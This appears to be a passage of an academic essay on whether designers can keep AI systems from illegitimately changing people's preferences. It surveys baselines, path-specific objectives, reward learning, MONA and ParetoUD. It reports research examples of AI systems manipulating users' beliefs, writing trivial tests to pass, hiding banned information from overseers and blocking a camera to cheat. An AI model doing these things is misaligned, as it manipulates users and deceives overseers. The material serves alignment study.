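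In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises judges who treat the current distribution of wealth and opportunities as neutral, so that leaving it alone seems impartial and changing it seems partisan. His main example is *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The judges saw the limit as interference in a free market. Sunstein answers that law had already shaped that market, because the rules of property and contract determined what bakers and their employers could demand of each other. He also argues that people tend to adjust what they want to what they can get, so a preference formed under unjust conditions is poor evidence that the conditions are acceptable.

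Suppose Leila grew up in a town where families and employers keep women out of paid work. She tells her study assistant that she does not want a career, and without the assistant she would still not want one. By the standard of inaction, the assistant influences her if it mentions a nursing course but not if it leaves the course out. Sunstein's argument implies that leaving it out is no more neutral than mentioning it, because the omission helps preserve a preference that other people's rules produced.

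But every preference has a social history, including an ambitious lawyer's desire for a career, so a town's influence on what Leila wants isn't enough to discredit her preference. A designer who treats her history differently from the lawyer's has to judge that the exclusion of women is unjust, or that it gave her too few options for her preference to carry much weight. Sunstein's argument therefore undermines the claim that silence is neutral, but it doesn't follow that the assistant should speak.

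### A baseline as a cautious choice

Baselines are best defended as paths that people can trust not to go too badly, without claiming that they are neutral or good. Carroll and colleagues defend theirs this way in the 2022 study. They do not claim to know which preference changes are good, and they treat a large departure from a baseline as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of wrongdoing. ParetoUD similarly uses inaction as a fallback when a person's possible selves disagree.

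There are good reasons for such caution. A recommender with millions of users can push them all in the same direction, as the long-run system did in the simulation. The mistakes people make without it are probably more varied, and so easier for others to notice and correct. Developers also know little about their systems' long-term effects. A developer can admit that advertisers shaped Farah's tastes and still decline to reshape them, just as a doctor can refuse to prescribe an untested drug without claiming that the illness is good for the patient.

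A government can take the same attitude. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Australia's government moved towards making time-ordered feeds the default on social media in 2026. Someone could support this without believing that time order is neutral, perhaps because time order is simple and easy to inspect. The middle thesis allows procedural reasons like these. But the experiment on X suggests that the change might do little to reverse the effects ranking has already had on existing users.

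Designers can also trust several paths at once, but then they have to decide how to combine them. Farah's score of 62 is safe if it only has to be within 5 points of one of the six baselines. If it has to be within 5 points of all six, no score is safe, because the baselines range from 30 to 70. The 2022 study avoids a strict rule by adding up the ratings, but it still has to choose how to weight them, and it weights them equally.

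The defence is weakest where the unassisted path is dangerous. Hassan may lose his home, and Erin may die without insulin. It would be absurd to call those paths safe, so the designer needs exceptions, and therefore some view about which outcomes are bad enough to justify one. That view can be modest, because the exceptions need not favour one of a person's selves over another. Hassan probably never wants to be homeless, whatever the time of day, and Erin does not want to die even while she believes that insulin is poison.

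There is no such agreement in Leila's case. If the assistant stays near the baseline, the Leila who would have loved nursing never comes to exist, just as energised Diana never does. A cautious designer can accept that loss without claiming that Leila is better off at home, by arguing that assistants that try to correct people's upbringing would do more damage overall. This argument compares two kinds of error. But to estimate the damage, the designer has to decide which of the changes assistants might cause count as damage, and the baseline does not contain that information.

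## Removing the incentive to influence

If designers could build an AI that gains nothing by changing what people want, they would not have to decide which changes count as damage. A doctor who earns commission on a drug has a reason to talk patients into taking it. A hospital can remove that reason by paying her a fixed salary, without anyone having to decide which drugs patients ought to want. Her advice will still affect what they choose, but she won't profit from steering them.

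If designers can identify and remove the reward an assistant gets for changing what a user wants, they may not need a view about what the user should want. This is the strongest argument for treating the problem as technical.

### Scoring actions as if preferences had not moved

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general way to remove the incentive to influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Preferences are their main example. Designers may think it wrong to rank people's political views at all, or they may believe a ranking exists but not trust themselves to write it down. A share price can also be delicate, because rewarding an AI for moving it could amount to market manipulation.

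The method needs a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from the AI's action to the things it affects, and from those things to the reward. It then works as follows:

1. The designers divide the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and everything else.
2. They choose a default action, $\bar a$.
3. For each decision, they simulate how $Z$ would develop if the AI took the default action. Call this $Z_{\bar a}$.
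4. They simulate what a candidate action $a$ would do to everything else, while $Z$ follows the course from step 3.
5. They score $a$ by the total reward in this mixed scenario.

An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ by $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is how the delicate part would develop after $a$. The path-specific objective uses $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$ instead. It is "path-specific" because it counts only the effects of the action that reach the reward without passing through $Z$.

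Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the instrumental control incentive, a term from earlier work on causal diagrams. An AI has a control incentive over a variable if it could get a different score by setting that variable separately from its action. This is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the variable, to the reward. Replacing $Z_a$ with $Z_{\bar a}$ in effect deletes every arrow by which the action could reach $Z$, directly or through the rest of the world, so no such chain remains and the AI has no control incentive over $Z$.

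Their example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get through only by barging them into the river. An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way. If the person's position is instead treated as delicate and held at "on the path", the short way earns nothing whether or not the agent has barged, so the agent takes the long way.

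| Agent | What it does | Points | Points with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the short way if the person has ended up in the river, and otherwise the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this example the designers could simply have used the penalty. The method is for cases in which nobody knows how to write one.

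The last row shows how the agent responds to accidents. When a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent takes the short way, because each new decision starts from where the person actually is. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. If Farah happens to discover jazz, her video app should be able to play it.

In Bob's case, the drawback is that the AI keeps showing him the material if an accident convinces him, even though the objective never gives it a reason to convince him. Suppose his preference state is delicate and inaction is the default. While he is unconvinced, the AI gets no credit for the ratings he would give later if convinced, so it leaves him alone. But if a random error exposes him to the material once, he becomes convinced, and at the next decision showing him more scores higher than doing nothing. The AI shows him more,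 which keeps him convinced, and the same happens at every later step.

### Side effects in a simulated recommender

Removing the control incentive therefore protects people only if the AI's unintended effects on them are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when fumbled with or used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

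They tested the method on a recommender simulation that David Krueger and colleagues built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on an article visit more often afterwards, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Each run lasts 2,000 steps. The recommenders learn from clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring ones replace the worst. This copying creates the incentive to influence users, because a recommender that has made its users more predictable scores higher and is more likely to be copied.

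Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence loyalty. They scored each recommender as if its users' preferences had developed in one of three ways: staying as they were at the start, changing as they would under random recommendations, or following a simple rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at each step. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as in ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer.

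But preferences still drifted. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that users in this simulation are not stable in the required sense. Another method, which moved recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

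The experiment is good evidence that designers can easily remove an incentive to change preferences when they control the simulation. It is weaker evidence that users were better off. Farquhar and colleagues could check the ice-cream agent's result against a penalty for barging, but they had no such check here because, as they say, they did not know what would be desirable for the users' preferences.

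Using the method on real people is also harder. Except for effects that take a single step, no experiment can measure the score the method needs. Researchers can observe Farah after she sees a video, or someone like her who didn't see it, but not a Farah who saw the video and whose tastes then developed as if she hadn't. They have to rely on a model of her mind, and an error in the model could bring back some of the credit they meant to remove.

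### Two definitions of an incentive

A system can have no control incentive over someone's preferences and still have an influence incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it, if all its best policies change those preferences as a side effect. For example, Derek's assistant under initial reward makes him a poet, which changes what he wants, but it would gain nothing from being able to set his later preferences.

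Carroll and colleagues include such side effects on purpose. Methods that remove only the control incentive rely on side effects usually being more innocent than the results of deliberate steering. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, citing the drift in the recommender simulation.

They describe their definition of influence incentives as broader than the older definition of control incentives. It covers more kinds of influence, but it misses a case that the older one detects. With real-time reward and a horizon of two steps, the AI earns 20 points by leaving Bob alone and 0 by influencing him, so it has no influence incentive. But if it could make Bob a believer without showing him anything at the first step, it would collect 10 points and then 100. It therefore has a control incentive over his beliefs, but the only available way to change them loses more reward than it gains. A developer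 who checked only for influence incentives would pass this system, and it might start converting people once it became more persuasive.

The two definitions address different worries. A control incentive can get more dangerous as a system improves, because the system gets better at finding changes that serve its objective. Side effects are less prone to this. If Derek's friends found a way for him to enjoy poetry after all, for example, his assistant would have no reason to interfere. But Derek may care little whether his misery was a means or a side effect. A designer who wants to protect him from both has to forbid every policy that alters his preferences. The constrained objective does this, but it also rules out most useful help.

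### Learning values without steering the evidence

So far the AI knows how each action will be rated. An AI that learns what people want while it acts has another way to make its task easier, which is to influence the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's goal is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while a doctor's yields 1. The child therefore scores better if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can bring that about depends on what the parents would say:

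| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability | Nothing, since either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Change the answer when the parents disagree, but not the 50% chance of hearing "banker" | Unriggable but influenceable |
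| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Pick the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the AI's policy cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires that the correct reward function depend only on facts about the world that the AI does not control:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

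Here $h$ is the record of everything the AI has done and observed, $\mu$ is a possible world, and $\eta$ is a rule, fixed beforehand, that gives the probability for each possible world that reward function $R$ is correct. The AI can learn which world it is in by acting, but it can't change which reward function is correct in that world.

Riggable processes lead to strange behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever career the child ends up with, the child in the last row should still ask her, for 9 points instead of 1. In a small simulation, Armstrong and colleagues also found that an agent would not ask. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent's model included this. Until it asked, though, its score weighted the two careers equally, so it went straight for the banker's money, expecting 4.9 points. Judged by the doctor's goal, it got −0.1, when it could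 have had 0.9.

An unriggable process can still give an AI an incentive to influence its goal. Suppose a chess program plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that the other side should win, without changing which side it will play. White winning and black winning each still have a 50% chance of being the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by reversing the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

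Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two conditions are nevertheless equivalent on average if the set of possible worlds is large enough. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore with the same best policies. In the middle row of the table, one such process has the following rule:

| What the parents would say | Reward function |
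|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

Suppose the child asks the mother, who says "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the child averages the first two lines and gets exactly the banker's reward. But this is an odd account of what the parents value, since neither said that success as a doctor should count against a child whose parents both favour banking.

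The theorem applies to the chess program too, so some uninfluenceable process also makes it lose on purpose. An AI that meets the stronger condition treats values as facts to discover, but the condition does not guarantee that $\eta$ picks out the right facts.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an AI to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour's time, the AI can write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing one. This method again makes a comparison with a default. In the simulation, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected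 5.2 points. Scored by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, while the agent that used the default averaged 5.0. If the default had been to walk to the father, the ordinary agent would have been right to ask him.

### An overseer's approval in place of a default

More recent work applies the analysis of control incentives to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to train a system to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The short horizon removes any incentive to control later states and rewards, and the overseer's foresight makes up for some of the lost planning.

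In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used that summary to decide on the loan. The designers built the data so that nationality helped predict the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality in the summary, for example by describing the same finances in a more doubtful tone.

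The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden hints returned. The overseer has to judge a plan by how good it looks beforehand, not by whether it worked. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also point out that MONA leaves the system with an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action, and does nothing about flattery within a single reply. If Alice is the overseer, MONA doesn't protect her from a single soothing remark that wins her approval.

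*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original researchers' data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. More training might help, but this is untested.

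None of these experiments involves changing preferences. If designers used MONA for an assistant like Alice's, the overseer would have to judge which long-term effects on her were useful. The method would replace the default action with the overseer's opinion of how her preferences should develop.

### The judgements that remain

Designers who use path-specific objectives first have to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt themselves call a complicated ethical decision. A defender can answer that marking Bob's political views as delicate does not rank one view above another. People of every party could agree that an AI should gain nothing by changing their votes. Designers who don't want to choose what is delicate could also adopt a procedural standard that treats everything in a person's mind as delicate.

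That standard removes too much. Suppose the makers of Carla's reminder device score it by whether she takes her tablets. A reminder works by changing what she knows. If her beliefs are treated as delicate, the makers must score the device as though she never learned that she had missed a dose, so it gets no credit for reminding her. They could protect only desires and exempt factual beliefs, but that would leave Bob unprotected, because his conversion is a change in factual belief. To help Carla and protect Bob, they need to say which ways of changing a mind are acceptable. This is a substantive moral choice, even though it doesn't rank anyone's preferences. The recommender experiment also involves such a choice. Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty unprotected because they thought it fine to win loyalty through good service, but a designer who worried about compulsive use might have protected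 it.

The default action raises the same question of authority as any other baseline. The proof doesn't help to answer it, because it holds for every default that does not depend on the AI's own action. Three different defaults gave similar results in the recommender simulation, but probably because preferences there changed slowly, which kept the three reference courses close together. In the example of the parents, the default determines whose answer counts. Designers can choose it on procedural grounds, perhaps because one parent is easier to reach, but if they choose the mother because they think she knows better what makes a good life, they are making a substantive choice.

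Stability requires that an assistant's side effects are unlikely to be bad. Experiments can measure how often those side effects change people's preferences, and in which direction, but they can settle whether the système is stable only once people agree on what is bad. A defender can reply that people often do agree. For example, Farquhar and colleagues describe an unstable system in which the videos that a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, and nobody needs a theory of the good life to object to that. This reply works when all of a person's possible selves would object. But a radicalised user might not object, and then the designer has to take a side to call the effect bad.

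The rule $\eta$ is the hardest choice to settle on technical grounds. Learning it from evidence is circular, because the rule determines what the evidence means. For example, *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests giving more weight to some answers if a change in someone's moral judgements is legitimate, and using an error-tolerant training method if it is noise. The two techniques can infer different values from the same answers. A rule such as "use whatever Bob registered on 1 January" would be procedural, and it would make the learning process uninfluenceable if the date came before the AI's arrival. But designers make a substantive choice if they prefer his earlier answers because they think the later ones are less legitimate.

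Leaving the rule open for Bob to correct later would not work either. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Bob can rewrite the rule, an AI that scores better under some versions of it has a reason to influence what he writes.

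## Requiring agreement among a person's possible selves

Designers could avoid choosing which Bob to ask by giving every possible Bob a veto. ParetoUD, one of the eight objectives, works this way. Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, so that nobody has to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that at least one possible self considers worse than inaction.

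### Two conditions

Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total under policy $\pi$ when the person in preference state θ rates every step. The first condition, unambiguous desirability, requires that every reachable self rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

The second condition, Pareto efficiency, applies to the policies that meet the first. It rules out one of these policies if another is better according to some self and worse according to none. Inaction always meets the first condition, so the AI has at least one permitted policy.

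In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that neither of his possible selves would veto. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at $k$ of $H$ steps, unconvinced Bob's total is $10H - 110k$, so even one exposure leaves him below the $10H$ he gets from inaction. Convinced Bob would much prefer the exposure, but he can't use a veto to make the AI act.

If every self rates the same policy best, ParetoUD always selects it or an equally good one. Real-time reward may not, as in the earlier case with ratings of 5 and 0 against 25 and 20. Both selves there rate each intervention 5 points lower than not intervening, so ParetoUD rules it out.

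The protection applies only to expected totals, so a policy that usually helps someone a great deal but occasionally ruins them can still meet both conditions.

### A choice between two careers

Carroll and colleagues show what the rule can permit with the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or do nothing. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the AI encouraged, but all three possible selves think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. These invented ratings fit that description:

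| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about which policy is best. But every self prefers either career to staying stuck, so encouraging either one meets the first condition. Both policies also meet the second condition, since each is better than the other according to one self, but inaction does not. This result does not require comparing the cook's ratings with the teacher's, so multiplying the teacher's row by 1,000 would not change it.

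The rule doesn't determine which career the AI should encourage. An app that earned commission from a cookery school could push every undecided user towards cooking and still comply. The rule also permits tossing a coin, which gives the three selves expected ratings of 10, 7 and 7. A designer who wanted a fair way to choose could multiply the three selves' gains over inaction and pick the option with the largest product, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. The product is 490 for the coin toss and 400 for either career. Changing the scale of one self's ratings would multiply every product by the same amount, so this method doesn't need a common scale either. But it does require a view about what makes a division of gains fair.

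### Asking people before and after

Asking Taylor afterwards would not show which career the AI should have encouraged, because Taylor would be content with either. The same problem arises with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

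A change that the person did not want can also pass a test applied only afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free but would love being a parent. If the government nudged them into adopting a child, they would later be glad, yet the nudge seems wrong. Convinced Bob would be glad too. Thaler and Sunstein's test partly guards against this because it depends on what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without error. Under those conditions, Convinced Bob might change his mind. But Pettigrew points out that experts disagree about which ways of thinking are irrational, so anyone who applies the test may have to take sides in that disagreement.

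An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge, which resembles ParetoUD with two selves. Pettigrew argues that this fails as well. In his counterexample, someone who is thinking about adopting values the two possible lives as follows:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, or after remaining child-free | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

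The person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. ParetoUD would even rule out inaction. But the nudge leads to a life the person will give a value of 12, when they could have had one they would give a value of 120. Pettigrew thinks it would be better to remain child-free and live with slight regret.

His own test also requires approval at both times, but approval depends on a weighted average of the values of all the person's selves. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, becoming a parent scores 99 and remaining child-free scores 120, so the nudge fails the test. It would pass only if the present self had more than about 93% of the weight.

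Pettigrew's test can also approve a nudge that ParetoUD would block. In the earlier example of the person who would love being a parent, Pettigrew sets the initial values at 12 for a child-free life and 8 for parenthood. After adoption, the values become 4 and 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12, so the nudge is legitimate under his test even though the person initially preferred not to adopt. Both results depend on putting different selves' ratings on a shared scale, which ParetoUD does not require.

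Pettigrew wants the weights to come from the person, which spares the designer from choosing them. But he acknowledges that they are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. He also allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Unconvinced Bob might give convinced Bob no weight for this reason, and the test would then forbid the AI to convert unconvinced Bob. Bob would be making the moral judgement, but the designer would still have to decide to let each Bob's judgement count.

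### Choices that never conflict

Economists have proposed a similar rule based on choices instead of ratings. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider how to assess people's welfare when their choices vary with circumstances such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. Under their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone chooses fruit for tomorrow's lunch but switches to cake when lunch arrives, the rule ranks neither above the other.

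Bernheim and Rangel prove that this is the same as requiring agreement among selves if every set of options can occur in every circumstance and the person's choices in each circumstance follow a consistent ranking. One option is then better than another exactly when the "self" in every circumstance strictly prefers it. Economists can use the rule without believing that a person contains several selves.

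They also prove that no rule can rank more options than a unanimity rule does without overruling some of the person's choices. If a rule ranked fruit above cake even though the person sometimes chooses cake when fruit is available, it would imply that the person chose the worse option on those occasions. Better mathematics therefore cannot remove the unanimity rule's caution. To help in more cases, an AI has to act against what at least one self would choose.

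Unlike ParetoUD, their rule has no default. If unconvinced Bob would choose to be left alone and convinced Bob would choose the conspiracy theories, neither option is better under their rule, which gives no further guidance. ParetoUD requires the AI to do nothing in the same case.

### The advantage of inaction

This special treatment of inaction can decide the outcome. Suppose Bob already uses a feed that shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the designers of a new version count leaving the feed unchanged as "doing nothing". Convinced Bob rates the existing feed at +100 per step and loses 200 points each time the new version withholds the material, so he can veto any reduction and the feed has to stay as it is. Bob's ratings are the same as before, but the veto that previously kept the AI from producing this outlook now protects it.

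A unanimity rule therefore favours whichever self likes the default, and designers need a separate reason to give that default authority, as they do with any baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only permitted policy, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for an app that promotes conspiracy theories, but it is less helpful for Erin, who believes that insulin is poison. If her ratings match Bob's, ParetoUD forbids the assistant to explain the evidence, and she may die.

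### Who gets a veto

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self who could come into existence under at least one policy, including policies that the AI will never follow. Oddly, this means that a system can lose permission to help as it becomes more persuasive. Suppose Carla wants reminders to take her blood-pressure tablets. A simple device may remind her because it cannot change that wish. Its makers then replace it with a chatbot that could, by lying to her for weeks, convince her that the tablets are part of a plot. If she believed that, she would prefer no reminders. Because the chatbot could produce this version of Carla, ParetoUD forbids it to remind the actual Carla, even if it never lies to her.

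Adding selves also weakens the second condition. Carroll and colleagues note that each new self makes it harder for one policy to beat another according to every self. With more selves, fewer policies may meet the first condition, but the second may also eliminate fewer of those that do.

Developers would also need to know how selves who may never exist would rate each policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from people already in the relevant preference states. That works only if people in the same state rate things alike and change in the same ways. Carla's developers would have to find people who believe their tablets are part of a plot and assume she would come to resemble them.

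Designers could try to exclude the strange selves. Bernheim and Rangel similarly let analysts exclude choices made in suspect circumstances so that they can rank more options. Their clearest ground for exclusion is that the person misunderstood the available options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that these visitors prefer to be hit by a car. On the same ground, designers could exclude the Erin who thinks insulin is poison and the Carla who believes in the plot. Evidence can show that both are mistaken, and excluding preferences that rest on factual mistakes is a procedural standard.

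This does not help with tired Diana, who may understand well what exercise would do for her. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between the choices people make in advance and those they make in the moment. Some would trust the advance choice because it avoids temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. The choices themselves cannot settle this. Asking people which of their choices should count does not help either, because they would have to answer in advance, and whether to trust advance choices is the point in dispute.

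Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that treating a choice as flawed requires a standard of correctness. The medical facts can provide that standard for Erin, but Diana's would have to include a view about whether her tired or energised self is the better judge of how she should live, and that is a substantive moral choice.

### Agreement on a change for the worse

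The objections so far have concerned selves who disagree. Charlie's case raises the question of whether agreement is enough. He wants to drink two units of water, but the assistant can get him to do so only by making him anxious enough to aim for three.

The original Charlie rates drinking one unit at −1 and two at 0. The anxious Charlie rates two units at −5 and would rate one unit even lower, because he would miss his target by more and worry just as much. A Charlie who aimed for four units would also prefer two to one. Since every self prefers the result to inaction, ParetoUD permits the assistant to make him anxious and discards the policy of leaving him alone.

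Charlie's rating of his own situation nevertheless falls from −1 to −5. None of his selves objects, because each compares the two policies with his own level of worry held constant. The original Charlie counts the extra water but not the anxiety, and the anxious Charlie is anxious in both situations he compares. The same problem arises in Pettigrew's example of the person who prefers parenthood both before and after adopting. Each self compares the two lives by its own values, and neither counts the drop from one self's ratings to the other's.

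Carroll and colleagues label this policy hard to assess. Someone who thinks that drinking enough water is worth some anxiety could accept it. But it shows that a policy can have unanimous approval, as ParetoUD measures it, and still change a person in a way that many people would consider harmful.

The problem arises partly because the model's reward functions cannot directly rate a change of preference state. If they could, the original Charlie might deduct 3 points for becoming anxious. Drinking two units would then be worth −3 to him, less than inaction, so he could veto the policy. This fix works only if at least one self objects to the method. If Charlie trusted the assistant so completely that none of his selves minded being frightened, anyone who still thought it wrong would need a standard other than agreement.

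### Which thesis the rule escapes

The strong thesis does not hold for ParetoUD in its pure form, because designers can adopt it without deciding which of Bob's outlooks is better or which ways of changing his mind are legitimate. They can give every self a veto simply because people disagree about how to rank the selves. A critic could object that giving a manipulated self a veto treats manipulation as legitimate, but a country can give everyone a vote without endorsing everyone's opinions.

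The weak thesis still applies to the rule, because someone has to decide that the protection is worth the lost help. The middle thesis more or less applies too, because ignoring how a preference came about, as ParetoUD does, is a procedural choice, and so is choosing a default. Designers can make both choices for reasons such as caution or simplicity.

They avoid the strong thesis only if they accept what the pure rule permits and forbids. They could let the assistant talk to Erin by excluding selves who are mistaken about the facts, and that change would still be procedural. But to let the trainer nudge Diana, they would have to give her energised self more authority than her tired one. To stop the assistant from frightening Charlie when none of his selves objects, they would have to judge that fear is the wrong way to change what he wants.

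## Judging how a preference changed

A designer can think it is wrong to use fear to change what Charlie wants without having a view about how much water he should drink. This suggests a middle position in which designers could set standards only for how people's preferences change, without ranking the preferences themselves. Similarly, we can object to how a cult recruits without objecting to what its members come to enjoy.

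Such standards are procedural, but adopting one to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence is still a substantive moral choice. The middle position remains attractive if that choice is modest. Ideally, designers could state the standard in terms anyone can check, and people who disagree about how to live could all accept it.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann (2023) argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She concludes that designers should make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

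Ammann argues that preferences are malleable because human minds are limited. People keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they can't have had a view about each one from the start. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a strong state can keep the peace, and the early feeling does not determine which. One objection is that only people's means change, so someone who learns to love poetry has merely found a new way to get pleasure, which they valued all along. Ammann replies that critics can always invent a deeper, fixed value to explain away any change, so the explanation rules nothing out. The dispute matters little to designers, because even if Bob wanted nothing but the truth throughout, an AI that convinced him of a conspiracy theory would have changed how he rates everything it does next.

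To show that legitimacy depends on the process, she describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplied a stream of videos about it. Since all three end up with the same taste, if we judge the three changes differently, the reason can't be our view of jazz. The cases of Bob and Diana, by contrast, share a structure but differ in what the person comes to want.

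Ammann explains the difference in terms of self-determination, meaning how far people direct a change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a faint grasp of something good that he could not yet fully appreciate. The cult took away Elsa's ability to stop, even if she freely chose to attend the first meetings. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and the company had commercial reasons to keep showing them. Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point.

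An AI can violate this standard by steering people towards whatever makes its task easier. For example, an assistant might improve its guesses about dinner by narrowing its user's tastes to burgers and fries. Ammann expects such systems to make people more predictable, but an AI could also gain by making someone erratic and easy to please.

Her worry about blocked changes draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow what people notice. A school that judges students by their average grade may gradually stop noticing curiosity and wisdom. An assistant that suggests hobbies from a fixed list of its user's interests may keep the user from discovering anything new. By this standard, an assistant can wrong people just by keeping their preferences the same.

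### People who bind their future selves

People who direct a change in their own preferences can usually also stop it, but not always. Suppose Hassan, who is addicted to online betting, asks his assistant to block every betting site for a year and to ignore any request to lift the block. By the end of the year he no longer wants to bet. He chose this change, and few people would call the result illegitimate, even though he gave up the power to stop it and would have used that power on many evenings.

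A defender of self-determination could judge the process by what Hassan decided at the start. By that standard, someone who agrees to spend a month at a cult's retreat and promises not to leave has also determined the result. Requiring that people be able to stop at any moment would protect the recruit but forbid Hassan's block. The defender could instead ask whether each of them understood what they were agreeing to. That test would rule out the retreat if the cult hid its methods, but not if the recruit knew about them and agreed anyway. A designer who still objects to the retreat has to explain why Hassan may bind his later self but the recruit may not.

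Ammann accepts that her standard rules out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process let people back out. She thinks abandoning the standard would risk much worse. That risk is a good reason for caution about a button that affects everyone, but a weaker reason to refuse Hassan, who asked for help with his own life.

### Five conditions for acceptable change

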